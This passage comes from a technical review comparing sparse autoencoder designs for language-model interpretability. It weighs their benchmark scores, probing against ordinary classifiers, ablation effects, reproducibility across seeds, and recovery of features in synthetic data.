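JumpReLU is ahead in ten of the twelve comparisons, which reverses SAEBench's order on the curve at low L0. But nearly all the gaps are between 0.01 and 0.03, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that changing only a test's random seed can move some of these scores by about as much. The ten wins also may not be independent, because each layer's scores may come from the same few SAEs. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the designs perform similarly than that JumpReLU is better.

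The ranking can also depend on L0. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU was much better at sparse probing at high L0. The paper's tentative explanation is that JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which can stay near the right value for that latent. In SAEBench, most designs recover about the same share of the loss at an L0 of 100 to 500, so a plot of loss recovered against L0 might not reveal such a difference.

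### Matryoshka's nested loss

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, are meant to prevent absorption. The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE must reconstruct the activation several times, first with only the early latents and then with more and more of them. The version for Gemma 2 2B uses five nested dictionaries:

loss = error with the first 2,048 latents + error with the first 6,144 + error with the first 14,336 + error with the first 30,720 + error with all 65,536

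The loss also includes an AuxK term for dead latents. Early latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they are most useful when they represent general concepts, while latents near the end contribute only to the last reconstruction and can specialise.

For example, suppose the activation on "Lily" is the sum of a "female name" direction and a "Lily" direction, both of length one and at right angles. The "female name" latent is in the early group and the "Lily" latent is in a later one. With two nested dictionaries, the squared errors are as follows.

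| What fires on "Lily" | Active latents | Error with early latents | Error with all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lily" latent alone, containing both directions | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "Female name" latent and "Lily" latent | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the reconstruction error with all latents. Both solutions have zero error by that measure, and the absorbing one leaves an active latent free for something else. The Matryoshka loss adds the error of the early reconstruction, so absorption raises the loss from 1 to 2. Absorption can still happen between latents in the same group, because the "Lily" latent would then be available for the early reconstruction too. But the early groups are small, so using their latents for single names leaves less room for broader features.

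Bussmann and colleagues found this example in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-word latent that still fired on the name.

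In the experiments on Gemma, the Matryoshka SAEs used BatchTopK's selection rule. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE is the special case with just one dictionary in the loss, so comparing the two isolates the effect of nesting. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

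Matryoshka autoencoders scored two percentage points lower on reconstruction but reduced absorption tenfold. At higher L0s, their reconstructions were less accurate than those of the other designs, but the language model predicted the next token about as well from them.

The nested loss also seems to work without BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues built a toy dataset from 20 features arranged in a tree, where a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on it, both with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. In the ordinary SAE, the general latents did not fire when the specific ones did. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost exactly.

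Weakening the nesting moved the results back towards BatchTopK. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss, the language model's predictions improved to about BatchTopK's level, but absorption and SCR got worse. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further but made loss recovered and automated interpretability significantly worse. These experiments used only 200 million training tokens, but the tradeoff changed with the strength of the nesting, which is good evidence that the nested loss causes it.

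In a further test, Bussmann and colleagues measured how much the decoder directions have in common. They trained a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the decoder directions of the first, using four of its own latents on average for each direction. The smaller SAE can do this more accurately if many directions are combinations of the same few parts. For dictionaries of about 37,000 latents, it explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK directions and 42% in Matryoshka directions, so the Matryoshka latents shared less information with one another.

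Using five nested dictionaries increased the training time of Matryoshka SAEs by about 50%, and the researcher has to choose the dictionary sizes. Matryoshka SAEs also showed no advantage on the chess model from the earlier board-game study, where the correct features are best known. They were about level with ReLU, p-annealing, Gated and TopK at L0s up to 150, and somewhat worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model's activations have only 512 entries, so an L0 of 150 is a large fraction of its capacity. That may explain the decline at high L0, but not the lack of an advantage at low L0.

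The two studies that favour Matryoshka are not fully independent, because Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both and the studies share baseline SAEs.

### Effects of width and L0

A wider dictionary usually improves reconstruction, but SAEBench shows that it can make the latents worse at separating concepts. The table summarises the effects of width and L0 on Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Wider dictionary | Higher L0 |
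|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Often worse |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka | Better |
| SCR | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka | Often best at moderate values |
| TPP | Worse in Gemma Scope | Better, even above 400 |
| Sparse probing | Worse at an early layer, mixed at later ones | Often best at moderate values |

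RAVEL scores also improve as L0 rises. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that in a very sparse SAE, each active latent has to represent several concepts, which makes those concepts harder to change separately. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, because no single value is best for every measure.

The decline with width fits the account of absorption. More latents allow the SAE to represent more special cases, and a latent for a special case can keep a general latent from firing on it. SCR might decline for a simpler reason, since zeroing 20 latents changes a smaller fraction of a dictionary with 65,000 latents than of one with 16,000. Karvonen and colleagues therefore varied the number of zeroed latents from 5 to 500, and most designs still got worse with width.

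SAEBench describes Matryoshka as the only design that improves on disentanglement with width. This is too strong for SCR, where the more detailed results show ReLU also improving as its width increases from 16,000 to 65,000, though from the lowest scores of any design. Every SAE had the same number of training tokens regardless of width, and the widest may have needed more, so incomplete training could explain part of the decline with width. More training might not remove the decline, however, because absorption rises as training continues.

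Gemma Scope extends the range of widths, with dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million latents. Loss recovered and automated interpretability kept improving with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP kept getting worse. The layer also mattered, with unlearning scores near zero at the latest layer tested in each model, whatever the width.

Matryoshka's lead is clearest at a width of 65,000 latents and may shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries. Matryoshka is often no better than the other designs when L0 is above 200.

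### A smaller model and a narrow set of concepts

On Pythia-160M, reconstruction followed much the same pattern as on Gemma 2 2B, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. The other tests that depend on labelled concepts also gave substantially different results. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the language model, since even a good SAE can't find clean latents for professions and spelling if Pythia represents them only weakly. This is plausible, but two language models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. One such difference is that a dictionary of 65,000 latents has about 85 latents per dimension of Pythia's activations and 28 per dimension of Gemma's.

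In another check, Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs trained on the real model generally scored higher, as expected, but on TPP they scored lower than those trained on the random one. The researchers caution that the scores are not really comparable, because the classifiers start from lower accuracy on a random model. In his 2026 audit, Chanin concluded that neither TPP nor SCR should be used to evaluate SAEs, which would remove two of Matryoshka's leads.

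Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that labelled tests examine only a small fraction of each SAE's latents, which makes some results noisy. They consider the differences on SCR and absorption large enough to stand out, with margins of 30% to 40% for Matryoshka. They also advise against combining the eight measures into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

Counting how many tests each design wins has the same problem, because SCR and TPP use only the same two collections of text, biographies and Amazon reviews, and sparse probing uses both along with three others. A design that happens to represent professions and product categories well could gain on all three tests. The absorption test does not use this data, but it covers only one kind of concept, the first letter of a word.

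## Probing, ablation and reproducibility tests

SAEBench's probing test compares SAEs with one another and with single entries of the residual stream. But a researcher who wants to detect a concept would normally train a classifier on the whole activation, which takes little compute and needs no SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAE latents can do better than such classifiers. Two of its co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had worked on the Gated and JumpReLU designs.

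### SAE probes against ordinary classifiers

A probe is a classifier trained on a language model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took the last token's activation at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best.

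Five kinds of probe trained on the model's activations served as baselines: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The SAE probe was a logistic regression on latents from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, using the 16 or 128 whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. Each probe was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

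If one trains many SAE probes and reports the best test score, some will beat the baselines by luck. To avoid this, the team imagined a researcher who tries every available method on each task, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then evaluates it on the test data. They compared the researcher's average test score with and without SAE probes among the available methods.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when the data are poor, because a few meaningful latents should leave less room for overfitting. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, with one class making up 5% of the examples, and with up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful average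 improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French test prompts, because it never fired on the French phrase. The latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

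In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baseline access to all the tokens, using a probe that learns which ones to attend to. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so they probably exclude some of the 60 datasets and are based on very few wins.

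The most favourable case for SAEs involved a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent's predictions seemed to conflict with the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression also exposed these errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression when both were tested on the mislabelled sentences with corrected labels.

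### Probing results by design

We cannot tell from these results which SAE design is best for probing, because the main experiments used only JumpReLU SAEs and a replication on Llama-3.1-8B used only TopK SAEs. If, for example, a ReLU SAE had an average AUC of 0.88, a newer design 0.91 and the baseline 0.94, the newer design would be an improvement over ReLU, but there would still be no reason to use either for probing.

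There is also reason to expect the baseline to outperform SAE probes whatever the SAE's design, because the SAE computes its latents from the activation. A probe on the whole activation therefore has access to everything the latents contain, plus whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Better reconstruction can reduce that loss of information, but to outperform the baseline, the latents would also have to make the concept easier to learn.

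In a separate experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE versions, arranged by publication date: ReLU with the 2023 recipe, ReLU with the April 2024 recipe, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, p-annealing and Matryoshka. The SAEBench team had trained these SAEs, each with 16,000 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each version, Kantamneni and colleagues averaged the AUC over all tasks and took the best result across its L0 values. Newer versions did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the scores varied far more than the trend would explain. There were hints of a similar small improvement in the other conditions.

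With only eight points, this test could easily miss a modest gain. Publication date is also a crude measure of quality, since p-annealing came out after BatchTopK but has a worse sparsity–reconstruction curve. Taking each version's best L0 probably favours high values, because a higher L0 gave better probes in the team's experiments on Gemma 2 9B. Most designs reconstruct about equally well at high L0, so the comparison may leave out the range where they differ most. It is fair to conclude that newer designs have not made a large difference to probing, though a small one remains possible.

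Results for JumpReLU and BatchTopK are similar on a newer language model, Qwen3-8B. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 65,000 latents at layer 17 of this model. The table shows the SAEs' accuracy on SAEBench's single-latent probing test after 500 million training tokens.

| L0 | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
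| About 87 | 66.9% | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| About 175 | 64.6% | 62.4% | 68.9% |

BatchTopK beats JumpReLU in one row and trails it in the other, by up to about two points. Matryoshka scores higher than both in each row, even though it recovers slightly less of the model's loss. Each figure comes from a single SAE, so the differences between BatchTopK and JumpReLU may be noise.

### Removing single-token latents

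Probing shows only that a latent carries information, whereas ablation tests whether the language model depends on it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used latents that fire on one word and its close variants, because their meaning is clear and their counterparts in other SAEs are easy to find. They subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation wherever it fired and measured the change in the model's score for that word. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested across several models, removing these latents lowered the score significantly more than removing comparable control latents did.

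Cho and colleagues counted a word as recovered if its rank after the ablation, read off at the same layer, was no more than twice its original value. With Llama Scope, a set of TopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, 97.7% of words recovered, compared with 62.1% for Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. But these published collections also differ in language model, training data and dictionary width, so the gap cannot be attributed to the activation function.

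Cho and colleagues therefore made three comparisons in which both SAEs worked on the same language model. The table shows how far the word's rank worsened. The last row uses a logarithmic scale, so its numbers cannot be compared with those in the other rows.

| Comparison | Main differences | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and Gemma Scope JumpReLU, 627 matched pairs | Design, width and recipe | 277.7 and 195.7 places |
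| TopK and JumpReLU, 142 matched pairs | Activation function | 199.5 and 311.0 places |
| Two JumpReLU SAEs | Recipe | 2.06 and 0.51 (medians, log₂) |

In the first row, removing BatchTopK latents did more damage than removing JumpReLU latents. The second row is the controlled test, with SAEs from one developer, all at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B with 18,432 latents. Here removing JumpReLU latents did more damage than removing TopK latents (p = 0.036), but the effect was small (rank-biserial correlation of 0.20). When the 142 pairs are ranked by the size of the difference, the pairs in which JumpReLU did more damage account for 60% of the summed ranks.

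Cho and colleagues treat the second row as a reversal of the first and conclude that the activation function cannot explain the difference between the collections. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the reversal is inexact because BatchTopK and TopK are different designs. A trained BatchTopK SAE normally has a fixed threshold, so the first row compares two SAEs with the same kind of encoder.

The controlled result also depends on the measure. When Cho and colleagues measured the model's raw score for the word instead of its rank, removing a TopK latent lowered the score by an average of 0.152 at k = 25, 0.094 at k = 50, 0.060 at k = 75 and 0.036 at k = 100. Removing a JumpReLU latent lowered it by about 0.04 whether L0 was 14, 26 or 95. The drop was therefore larger for TopK at three of its four sparsity levels, and nearly four times as large at k = 25. These averages do not use matched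 words, which may account for some of the disagreement between the rank and raw-score results. Even so, the experiment does not establish that the model depends more on one type of latent than the other.

It isn't obvious whether a large or a small effect from ablating a latent is better. If an SAE spreads one word over several latents, removing any one of them has little effect, which is a drawback for someone who wants to edit the model. But removing a latent that also represents other concepts could have a large effect because it removes those concepts too.

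### Differences in training recipe

The last row of the table compares the JumpReLU SAE from the controlled test with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAE at the same layer. If the logarithm is of the factor by which the word's rank worsened, the medians correspond to factors of about 4.2 and 1.4. The evidence for this difference is also much stronger than for the one between activation functions, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

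Cho and colleagues suggest that decoder length contributes, since Gemma Scope fixes every decoder direction at length one and the other SAE does not. Length alone cannot be the whole explanation, because the ablation subtracts the activation multiplied by the decoder direction, and halving one while doubling the other leaves that product unchanged. Fixing the length could still matter by affecting training. Differences in data or training time could also matter, and the two SAEs differ slightly in width.

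When a comparison takes each SAE design from a different published collection, the results may mostly reflect differences in training recipe. SAEBench's first version had this problem because its JumpReLU SAEs came from Gemma Scope. The team fixed it by training every design with the same recipe.

Cho and colleagues also counted single-token latents in SAEBench's 16,000-latent SAEs, which share a training recipe. These latents made up between 0.92% and 0.99% of the total for ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, but 0.38% for Gated and 0.42% for p-annealing. They read this as evidence that the activation function hardly matters at this layer. However, their method considers only the 1% of latents in each SAE whose decoder directions single out one word most sharply, then checks whether the match is close enough. No SAE could score above about 1%, which largely explains why the first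 five agree. The low figures for Gated and p-annealing are more informative, since more than half of their candidates failed the check.

### Training again with another seed

If an SAE finds the concepts a language model uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Each training run starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. Researchers compare the resulting dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

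In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on identical data from different starting weights. Only about 30% of latents were shared between runs on Llama-3-8B, according to the summary in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). At similar sparsity, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents between runs than TopK SAEs did, even though their sparsity–reconstruction curve was worse.

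SAEs may learn something stable even when they share few latents. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual latents often fail to recur while the subspaces they span largely do, and that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. High-frequency latents had shown the same pattern. Two dictionaries can divide the same plane along different axes, but the choice of axes matters to someone who wants to name and study a particular latent.

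### Training on more data

Ghosh and colleagues asked how many training tokens an SAE needs before its latents stabilize. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with an SAE of the same kind trained on 500 million. They reported reproducibility figures only for ReLU and BatchTopK.

They paired each latent in the smaller run with one in the larger run to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

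| Language model and design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Reconstruction quality barely reflects this. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered on average only 0.7 percentage points less of the model's loss than the 500-million-token SAEs, although just 2.2% of their latents passed the test. The two pairings agreed on a partner for 66.6% of latents, so the dictionaries were related, but the paired decoder directions had an average similarity of only 0.45.

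ReLU leads in every row, but its lead depends partly on the similarity cut-off. On Qwen3-8B at 50 million tokens, ReLU has more latents that match almost exactly, but BatchTopK leads at the lower cut-offs of 0.5 (49.5% against 41.4%) and 0.3 (72.8% against 61.7%). On Pythia-160M, ReLU stays ahead at all three cut-offs.

Some of ReLU's near-exact matches may not come from learning. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched ReLU latents, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (number 1507, for instance). With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, a latent that died early and never moved would count as perfectly reproduced. BatchTopK's AuxK loss keeps moving its dead latents, while the standard ReLU design has no such term. Excluding dead latents from the count would show whether this matters.

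The amount of training is also uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed and used each activation only once, but these statements can't both be true. With their batches of 2,048, one pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, while one pass over 500 million takes about 244,000. If the runs on less data took fewer steps, their low scores may reflect unfinished training as much as a lack of varied data.

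### Massive activations and the L1 penalty

Delisle and Tan compared SAEs trained with different seeds and looked separately at the latents that matter most to the language model. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's loss rises when the latent is zeroed in the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if any latent in the other SAE had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, which is a looser criterion than one-to-one pairing.

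In seven of the ten language models tested with TopK SAEs, the 50 most important latents were shared between runs less often than the dictionary as a whole. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of those 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents drawn at random.

Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, enormous values that many language models produce in a few entries of the activation vector at a few positions, often the first token. Because of them, a single direction, the first principal component, can account for most of the variance in the activations. Its share ranged from 70% to 99.9% in the middle layers they studied.

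An SAE can reconstruct one direction in many ways. For example, if an activation contains 10 units of a direction v, one latent that points along v can reconstruct it by firing at 10. Two latents at 60 degrees to v, on opposite sides, can also reconstruct it if both fire at 10. Each contributes 5 units along v and 8.66 units sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. Both solutions have zero error, so a TopK SAE that allows two active latents has the same training loss with either. Infinitely many other combinations work equally well, so training with different seeds produces different solutions.

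The same example explains why such latents look important. Setting one of the pair to zero removes 5 units of v from the reconstruction and also leaves 8.66 units of an unrelated direction uncancelled. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of the most important latents' contributions, and this alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss.

An L1 penalty does distinguish between the two solutions, because the activations add up to 10 in one and 20 in the other. ReLU SAEs should therefore learn similar latents from run to run. The table gives the percentage of the 50 most important latents that also appeared in a run with another seed, and its second column gives the first principal component's share of the variance.

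| Language model | Share of variance | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
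| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

ReLU SAEs are highly reproducible on every model. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reproduce poorly wherever one direction dominates, and they differ much less from each other than from ReLU. The reproducibility of Gated SAEs varies widely. One Gated run on Qwen diverged, and the result for Pythia-6.9B is sensitive to how the researchers set the sparsity.

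To test the explanation, Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. The share of important latents also found with another seed rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. Gated SAEs normally apply an L1 penalty only to the gate, and penalising their final activations as well raised the share on GPT-2 from 11% to 98%. With a weaker penalty, the share was 89% when the penalty's gradient went only to the magnitude parameters and 10% when it went only to the shared encoder directions.

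The 2024 designs seem to have lost something useful when they stopped applying the L1 penalty to the activations. This may not fully apply to JumpReLU as DeepMind trains it. Delisle and Tan set their JumpReLU thresholds on a schedule, whereas DeepMind learns them using an L0 penalty, which is higher for two active latents than for one. The dictionaries were also small, with only 3,072 latents for GPT-2, and were trained on only 5 million distinct activations.

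Dictionaries trained from different seeds can agree and still be misleading. For example, feature absorption can make a general latent stay silent on the same words in every run. In SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had the most feature absorption of any design.

A researcher can also fix the problem without changing the design. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training a TopK SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the overlap between runs in the 50 most important latents rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding latents partly aligned with that direction from the ranking worked about as well and needed no retraining. Neither remedy made whole dictionaries reproducible. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44–68% of all latents had a match in another run.

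## Whether the curve and the benchmarks identify the better dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse than BatchTopK SAEs but do better on several of SAEBench's tests. Either the sparsity–reconstruction curve or the tests could be misleading. Researchers can't settle the question with a language model, because nobody has a full list of the concepts it represents. They had a partial list for the chess and Othello models, and can have a complete one if they generate synthetic data. To do this, they choose the feature directions and add up a few of them to make each activation. They then train an SAE on these activations and check whether its dictionary contains the original directions.

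### How a wrong dictionary can reconstruct better

Synthetic data has a true L0, the average number of features present in an activation. An SAE with a lower L0 has to leave some features out. According to *Sparse but Wrong*, the SAE can reduce the resulting error by blending features that occur together, so the curve can favour an incorrect dictionary over a correct one.

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length one, and each has strength 1 when present. Only the first is present in 40% of activations, both are present in another 40%, and neither is present in the remaining 20%, so the true L0 is 1.2. An SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time, and each latent's encoder and decoder use the same direction. The second latent points along the second feature. The table compares two directions for the first latent.

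| First latent | Error when only the first feature is present | Error when both are present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 60:40 blend of both features | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

When both features are present, the blended latent reconstructs them with strengths of 1.15 and 0.77, close to the correct 1 and 1. When only the first is present, it reconstructs them with strengths of 0.69 and 0.46, so it adds the second feature even though it is absent. The average error is still less than half that of the correct dictionary.

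If the second latent can change too, the error falls to zero. This requires one latent for the first feature alone and another for the two together, the same kind of absorption as in the "Lily" example. If the SAE could activate two latents at once, the correct dictionary would also have zero error, so blending would have no advantage.

The paper proves a more general result for an SAE that activates the k strongest latents and has no bias vectors. Start from the correct dictionary and add a small amount ε of feature j to latent i. The average error then changes at the rate

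slope = −2 · P · (mean of mᵢmⱼ)

P is the share of activations on which feature j is present and latent i fires but latent j falls below the cut, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features on those activations. In the example, P is 0.4 and the slope is −0.8. Adding a tenth of the second feature (ε = 0.1) lowers the average error from 0.40 to about 0.32. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

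In the experiments, the sign of the blending depended on how the features were correlated. One toy model had five features, each present 40% of the time, giving a true L0 of 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8. When feature 0 tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four picked up a positive amount of it. When it tended not to occur with them, they picked up a negative amount, and when there was no correlation, they picked up none. The formula doesn't predict this, because strengths are positive, so the slope always favours positive blending. The difference may arise because the formula leaves out biases. A real SAE's decoder bias can supply the average contribution of a feature that the latents leave out, so the latents only have to capture departures from that average.

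Negative blending could be common in language, since most concepts are unrelated to one another. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

A larger toy model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary, but every latent in the trained SAE blended features. At an L0 of 18, some latents blended features, but many were correct. Starting at an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 during training produced the correct features, while starting at 2 and raising it to 11 left many latents wrong.

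This shows that a better curve doesn't necessarily mean a better dictionary, but it doesn't show that the curve ranks the 2024 designs incorrectly. The comparison is with an ideal dictionary that no existing method produces. Training pushes all the designs towards lower reconstruction error, which favours blending features when L0 is too low. Nobody has measured whether the designs with better curves blend more.

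The curve can also be misleading when L0 is too high. In Bal's toy model, raising k from 4 to 13 improved TopK's reconstruction but sharply reduced its recovery of the known features.

### Finding the right L0

If a low L0 causes blending, researchers need a way to detect blending in language models, where the true L0 is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, which blending should raise. For example, two latents that represent unrelated features at right angles have a similarity of 0, but if each also contains a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, their similarity rises to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

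To use the measure, a researcher trains SAEs at several values of L0 and looks for the value just above the point where the similarity starts to rise sharply as L0 falls. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, that value was about 200, where sparse probing also worked best. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the paper puts the right L0 at about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs it surveyed had an L0 below 100.

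These experiments cover BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but not TopK. According to the paper, the results should also hold for TopK because it is so similar to BatchTopK. In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's method settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

According to the paper, the measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are much too low than at finding the best one, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range of L0. It also agrees less well with probing at high L0. The right L0 also depends on width, falling from 11 to 7.6 when there were only 25 latents for the 50 features. An automatic search for the best L0 during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real language models.

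If an L0 of 200 is about right for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, all the designs SAEBench compared at that layer would be too sparse at an L0 below 100, the only range where their curves clearly differed. The curve would therefore separate the designs mainly where it is least reliable. The L0 of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend would also be too low.

### A synthetic model with 16,384 features

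A toy model with 50 features leaves out much of what makes language models difficult. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built one with 16,384 features in activations of 768 entries. It arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, where a child feature can occur only with its more general parent, and only one child of each parent can occur at a time. The intended frequencies range from 40% of activations for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and an average of 34 features are present at once.

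They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0s from 15 to 45, using five seeds for each L0. The comparison leaves out Gated and TopK but includes matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

One measure of feature recovery pairs latents with true features and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The other treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles and calculates its F1 score. The table gives the order for a version with deeper trees, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the same general pattern for the standard version.

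| Design | Reconstruction | Recovery of the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best |
| ReLU | Poor | Poor |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU recover more than ReLU, as the curve predicts, but the curve's predictions for Matryoshka and matching pursuit are wrong. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost identically in the standard version, and the differences between them on language models are also small and inconsistent.

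Matching pursuit reconstructs well partly because the features overlap. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap by packing the same features into fewer dimensions, the other designs reconstructed less accurately. Matching pursuit reconstructed more accurately but recovered the features less well. Its more flexible encoder seems to find combinations of latents that happen to add up to the right activation.

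Even Matryoshka's F1 score peaked at about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. Ordinary classifiers also outperformed SAE probes on Gemma 2 9B.

Matryoshka's lead needs some qualification because its nested loss is meant for features that form a hierarchy, and about two thirds of the features here do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested deeper trees but report no test without trees. They also gave Matryoshka a modified auxiliary loss that revives dead latents separately in each nested dictionary, which improved its results, especially at low L0. They tuned JumpReLU's settings for the synthetic data as well.

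The architectures ranked differently in a second synthetic test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of these features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings tested.

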